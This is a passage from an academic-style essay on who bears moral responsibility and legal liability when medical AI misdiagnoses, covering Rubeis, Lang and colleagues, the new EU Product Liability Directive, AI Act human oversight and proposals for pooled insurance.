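Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) pose the most direct challenge to Rubeis in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. The software, which has a better record than he does and has been right before when they disagreed, classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He defers to it and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. Without the software, he would have followed his own judgement.

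Lang and colleagues reject attempts to trace the whole error back to a person. Many people help cause such an outcome, but that alone does not make them morally responsible. They suspect that we settle on the human by elimination, because the machine can't be blamed. If the diagnosis was a joint effort, it is strange to blame only one partner.

Their own case is less clear than they suggest. They think little more could be expected of a radiologist who knows the software is usually right and has no way to resolve the disagreement, but he could have resolved it by ordering the biopsy. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so his suspicion could justify a biopsy even if the software was more likely to be right. They themselves mention that in tests, Google's mammogram software beat American radiologists on average but missed a cancer that all six radiologists had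 found.

If he did nothing wrong, however, Lang and colleagues propose that the parties voluntarily accept responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. They divide this responsibility by task. The hospital and its staff would explain the system's recommendations to patients and answer for harm afterwards. The developer and its programmers would anticipate where errors will occur and try to stop them from recurring. In the X-ray example, the developer would have to look for the weak 70% before the sale and repair it after the first complaint, and the hospital would have to answer to the patient.

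Lang and colleagues hold that a party that refuses to take responsibility does wrong, although nobody could blame it. This is an odd combination, and their argument for it brings them close to Rubeis. They say that everyone involved chose to build, buy or use a system knowing that nobody could explain its outputs. If so, these people are already answerable for that choice in the ordinary way, and admitting it is not a favour to the patient. Lang and colleagues would insist that this makes them responsible for choosing a system nobody could explain, not for the particular misdiagnosis. That difference is real but narrow, and it may not matter to a patient who wants an explanation and a remedy.

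Voluntary acceptance of responsibility is less reliable in practice. A company with good lawyers can decline it, and then the doctor, who has to face the family, accepts it by default. A hospital could prevent this by refusing to buy from any developer that won't accept responsibility in the contract.

*Meaningful Responsibilisation* defends a version centred on doctors. Wiliński and Ranisch argue that doctors can, and perhaps should, assume responsibility for outcomes caused by AI, as an extension of what they already owe their patients. They set two conditions, expertise and professional role, partly so that responsibility doesn't fall on people at random. The first condition could exclude many doctors. A doctor who can't judge whether a system works for her patients probably lacks the relevant expertise, and many clinicians say they can't judge this. Neither condition gives managers or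 programmers a reason to assume responsibility.

Any scheme for sharing responsibility also depends on whether the people who build these systems think they are partly responsible. In *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI*, Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) study how researchers think about responsibility as their work moves from the lab into practice. The study's title refers to "suspended responsibility" and to the "trouble" with including researchers in shared-responsibility models. If researchers think responsibility begins after they hand over their work, Lang and colleagues' division of responsibility will fail at the stage where someone should have noticed the gap in the data.

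### Duties that are older than AI

In *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, Giubilini suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals what we expected of health professionals before AI and independently of it. Große (2026), a medical student, applies his distinctions to an AI stethoscope in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*. She argues that if the device misclassifies a murmur, the mistake does not reflect badly on the doctor's character. But the doctor must still be able to justify using the device, and can do so by pointing to its tested reliability without understanding the algorithm.

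Große goes further than Giubilini and traces the gap to institutions. If medical schools stop teaching students to listen to hearts because software does it better, the schools are accountable for what happens when the software is wrong and no one in the room can tell. An investigator who examined only the doctor's actions would miss the school's decision, which it may have made ten years earlier.

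This view suits Rubeis, since the duty to explain a treatment is also older than AI. Its weakness is that older duties don't cover newer professions. Doctors have codes of conduct and can lose their licence, whereas Smith and colleagues point out that software developers have no comparable professional duty of care towards patients. Examining what medicine has always required therefore helps establish what the radiologist owed, but is much less useful for establishing what the company owed.

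### Whether the claim closes the gap

Rubeis's claim rules out blaming the machine. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, add an argument for this that he doesn't make. They say that an agent must be able to recognise a decision as its own to be responsible for it, and that AI systems lack the self-awareness to do so. People can still suspend, reprogram or destroy a system, but only to prevent further harm. After an error, a hospital can therefore switch the software off the same day without first establishing who was at fault.

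Verdicchio and Perin conclude that responsibility falls on the humans who design, make, sell and use the system. The fact that the machine isn't to blame doesn't establish this on its own, since some misfortunes are nobody's fault. In the X-ray example, 2.5 tumours a year go undetected even with the fairer software and full staffing. If nobody could reasonably have built better software and the radiologists were careful, no one deserves blame for those misses. Someone still owes the patients an explanation, and someone has to decide whether 2.5 a year is acceptable. This is another reason to read Rubeis's claim as a demand rather than a description.

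For the other 5.5 tumours, there was never a gap in responsibility if the developer knew about the 70% and the managers knew that fewer radiologists would catch fewer tumours. The test results and the staffing plan would show whether they knew. Rubeis's claim that someone responsible must be found doesn't close the gap by itself, but it gives people a reason to look for that evidence.

A hospital that adopts the claim as its policy without naming who is responsible may make things worse. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) observe in *Percentages and reasons* that the demands for explainable AI and for "ultimate human responsibility" both fall on the physician. Developers and managers are human too, but they are not present when the patient asks what went wrong.

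## Compensating the patient under liability law

Rubeis has said little about liability. It isn't the subject of any of the seven main chapters in his book, and Karl Landsteiner University's summary of his 2024 German article doesn't mention it. His one clear remark on compensation, made to the University of Graz, is that early ethical work saves on compensation later. He doesn't say who saves. A developer saves only if it would otherwise have had to pay, and the patient may find it easier to get the money from someone else.

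A patient can claim against the clinician for negligence, against the hospital, or against the software manufacturer. All three routes exist in some form across Europe, but the rules of proof differ by country.

### Negligence by the clinician

The patient must prove that the clinician fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused the injury. Quinn explains in *Adapting to the Future* that English courts treat a doctor as careful if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. In Switzerland, according to the medical association FMH, the test is how a conscientious professional would have acted in a comparable situation.

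The patient with the missed tumour would need an expert to say that a competent radiologist would have seen it on that scan. He would also have to show that treatment a year earlier would have made a difference. If the tumour was barely visible to a human, he would probably lose, even if good software should have found it.

It is unclear how far relying on software counts as being careful. Quinn cites an English case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, for the rule that a doctor can meet her duty by asking a more senior colleague for help, and asks whether consulting an AI system might also meet it. One weakness of the comparison is that the senior colleague can be negligent, which leaves the patient someone to sue, but software can't be negligent. On Rubeis's view, whoever put the software in the colleague's place should be accountable for its mistakes.

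The standard of care also affects how doctors use AI. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe from a lawsuit, even if she ignores a correct AI recommendation to do something else. This gives her a reason to follow the software only when it recommends what she would have done anyway, so patients lose much of its benefit.

### Liability of the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. The patient still has to prove that the radiologist was negligent, but he can sue an employer that has the money to pay him.

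The patient can also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as poor training or too few staff. German law makes the doctor or the hospital operator liable for breaching duties under the treatment contract (Katzenmeier, 2024). This kind of claim fits the X-ray example better, since the hospital bought the tool and cut the staff, but causation is hard to prove. In the invented example, full staffing would have caught 3 of the 8 tumours that nobody detected, so the chance that the cuts made the difference for any one patient is 37.5%. English courts require causation to be more likely than not, so on these figures alone all eight patients would lose, although three of them would have been diagnosed earlier with full staffing. German courts usually require stronger proof, though they ease the patient's burden of proof after a gross error.

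A patient therefore needs evidence about his own scan. A log showing that the radiologist had it open for ten seconds would help him more than the staffing plan.

### Product liability and the new EU directive

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain why this route has been unattractive in England. The English statute follows the EU's old 1985 directive and appears not to cover software sold without hardware. Under the statute, courts judge the product as it was when it was supplied, so later updates and learning don't count. Proving a defect in an opaque system also requires expensive experts.

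The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces the 1985 rules. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. When deciding whether a system is defective, a court must consider the system's ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

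The directive also makes it easier for patients to get evidence and prove their claims. A patient who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer doesn't comply, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

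Suppose the patient belongs to the group whose tumours the X-ray tool detects only 70% of the time. He could demand the developer's test results for each group. The gap in the training data accounts for five in six of the software's misses in his group, so he has a much better case than the patients who sue over the staff cuts. Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, so the developer could not pay him less by pointing to the tired radiologist.

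A patient from the well-represented group would find it much harder to prove a defect. Software that misses 5% of tumours isn't defective merely because it missed his, since the test under the directive is what safety people may reasonably expect. A court would also be less likely to find a defect if the developer's instructions clearly stated the 70% figure, and the hospital that bought the tool anyway would then be the more natural defendant.

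The patient can't use any of this unless he knows that software read his scan. Rubeis gives health professionals a duty to explain treatment, but he doesn't mention that this explanation can also give patients the information they need to seek compensation.

The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so a patient harmed by such a defect may get nothing from the manufacturer. These defects are the law's nearest equivalent to the unforeseeable error in Matthias's argument. The developer of the X-ray tool could hardly use the defence, because testing the tool on each group would have revealed the problem.

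### When the directive applies

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. A tool that the hospital installed in 2025 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product. According to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*, a patient has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue expires ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, which could matter for cancer.

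Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the German Bundestag held its first reading of a bill on 4 March, and the law is planned to take effect on the deadline. Whether Austria will be ready is unconfirmed. If it is late, a patient in Graz can't simply rely on the directive against a private developer, because directives bind states. Austrian courts would have to apply the existing product liability act and read it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. In January, experts at the *Future Talk* (2026) of the Ärztekammer für Wien, the Vienna medical chamber, were still discussing what legal framework medical AI will need.

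The European Commission had planned similar help for negligence claims. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who sue a clinician or hospital for negligence therefore still depend on national rules of proof, without the new presumptions that will be available in claims against developers.

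### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a safety law and does not provide compensation for patients. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) point out in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that it can still influence who pays. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them. Giorgetti and colleagues think this confirms the doctor's role as supervisor and makes a court more likely to hold the doctor liable.

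They imagine a clinic that introduces a system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. Because the system is fast and performs better than humans in studies, the clinic has its doctors check outputs instead of fully examining patients, and gives each doctor more patients. In practice, these doctors are what Rubeis calls supervisors. They have too little time to question the system, so human oversight mainly provides someone to blame. Giorgetti and colleagues add that the doctor may take the blame for a workflow the hospital designed.

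The doctor can answer this by pointing to the Act, which also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that doubled a radiologist's worklist would find it hard to show that it had met this requirement. Under Article 14, overseers also need to be aware of automation bias.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the Act's requirements apply, a patient who shows that a developer broke one of them, such as the rule that training data be sufficiently representative,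 can ask the court to presume a defect. For almost 20 months after the new liability rules start, patients will instead have to show a breach of older medical device law or prove the defect some other way.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues model the term "liability sink" on the heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They expect it to become normal in Britain for clinicians to be liability sinks, partly because NHS guidance requires a professional to make the final decision, and partly because a product sold as decision support is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one sold as a diagnostic.

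The rules of proof make things worse for the doctor, because a claim against her requires less evidence than one against anyone further up the chain. Her employer's vicarious liability also ensures that someone can pay. She can in theory demand a contribution from the software company, but she would have to prove that the company was liable too, and its contract may exclude such claims. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford Teaching Hospitals, describes himself as "a potential liability sink" in the article's declaration of interests.

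The article is an argument from English law and cites no case in which a court held a clinician liable for an AI system's error. The metaphor also blurs the difference between paying damages and being found at fault. If the doctor is an employee, the hospital usually pays the damages, but she is the one found negligent, and she suffers the distress and damage to her reputation that follow. Lawton and colleagues mention that clinicians involved in errors can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, and they suspect this will be worse when nobody can explain the error and so nobody can learn from it.

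When it comes to compensation, the hospital is often the more likely liability sink. It pays the patient for a mistake that may have begun with the developer's data. Unless the hospital can recover that cost from the developer, the developer saves money on both ethics and compensation.

### Shared and pooled liability

One response is to change what the software does. Lawton and colleagues suggest systems that predict the results of each treatment, or highlight important data, and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. For diabetes, such a system might show the likely effect of insulin on blood sugar and on the risk of a heart attack. They think doctors could be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control. That is plausible for choosing a treatment, where the patient's wishes matter, but the change would help less with the X-ray tool, which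 already highlights suspicious areas and fails when it doesn't highlight one.

Another response is to widen the group that pays. According to Quartz, the legal scholar David Vladeck has suggested holding accountable everyone involved in using and implementing a system. Lawton and colleagues report a more detailed proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk through insurance. The patient could then receive compensation before anyone worked out whose mistake it was.

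Pooling can weaken the incentive Rubeis relies on. Suppose each undetected tumour costs €100,000 in compensation, and the developer and the hospital split the bill equally. With 8 undetected tumours a year, each pays €400,000. If the developer fixed its data, only 4 would go undetected, and each would pay €200,000. The repair would save the pool €400,000 a year but the developer only half of that, so the developer would lose money if the repair cost it €300,000 a year. Insurers can correct this by setting each party's premium according to the errors it could have prevented. This still requires someone to investigate the errors, but it would be the insurers, who have records of many cases, rather than a sick patient who has only their own.

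Austrian hospital law already provides for a modest form of pooling, through funds that can compensate hospital patients when the hospital's liability isn't clear. The money comes from a small daily charge on patients. Such a fund could help the man with the missed tumour, but the patients who pay for it had no part in the AI's data, design or purchase.

### Whether the law charges the right people

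The new directive brings the law closer to Rubeis's position. A patient harmed by a biased system can now sue the company that chose its data and design, and has a reasonable chance of getting the evidence. The company may have to pay even if it was careful. Rubeis needn't object to this, since paying compensation is one way for the company to take responsibility for a risk it chose to create.

Liability law differs from Rubeis's view on cost-cutting. A court asks whether the care was good enough and whether bad care caused the injury. Saving money is not in itself a legal wrong, and the harm from a staffing cut is spread over so many patients that few of them can prove their share of it. In the X-ray example, the hospital keeps the wages it saved and may pay nothing for the three extra tumours its radiologists miss each year. This is the financially viable misdiagnosis that Rubeis described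 to the University of Graz, and making developers liable does not prevent it. A health inspectorate could, because it can count the missed tumours before and after the cuts without having to prove which three patients the hospital failed.
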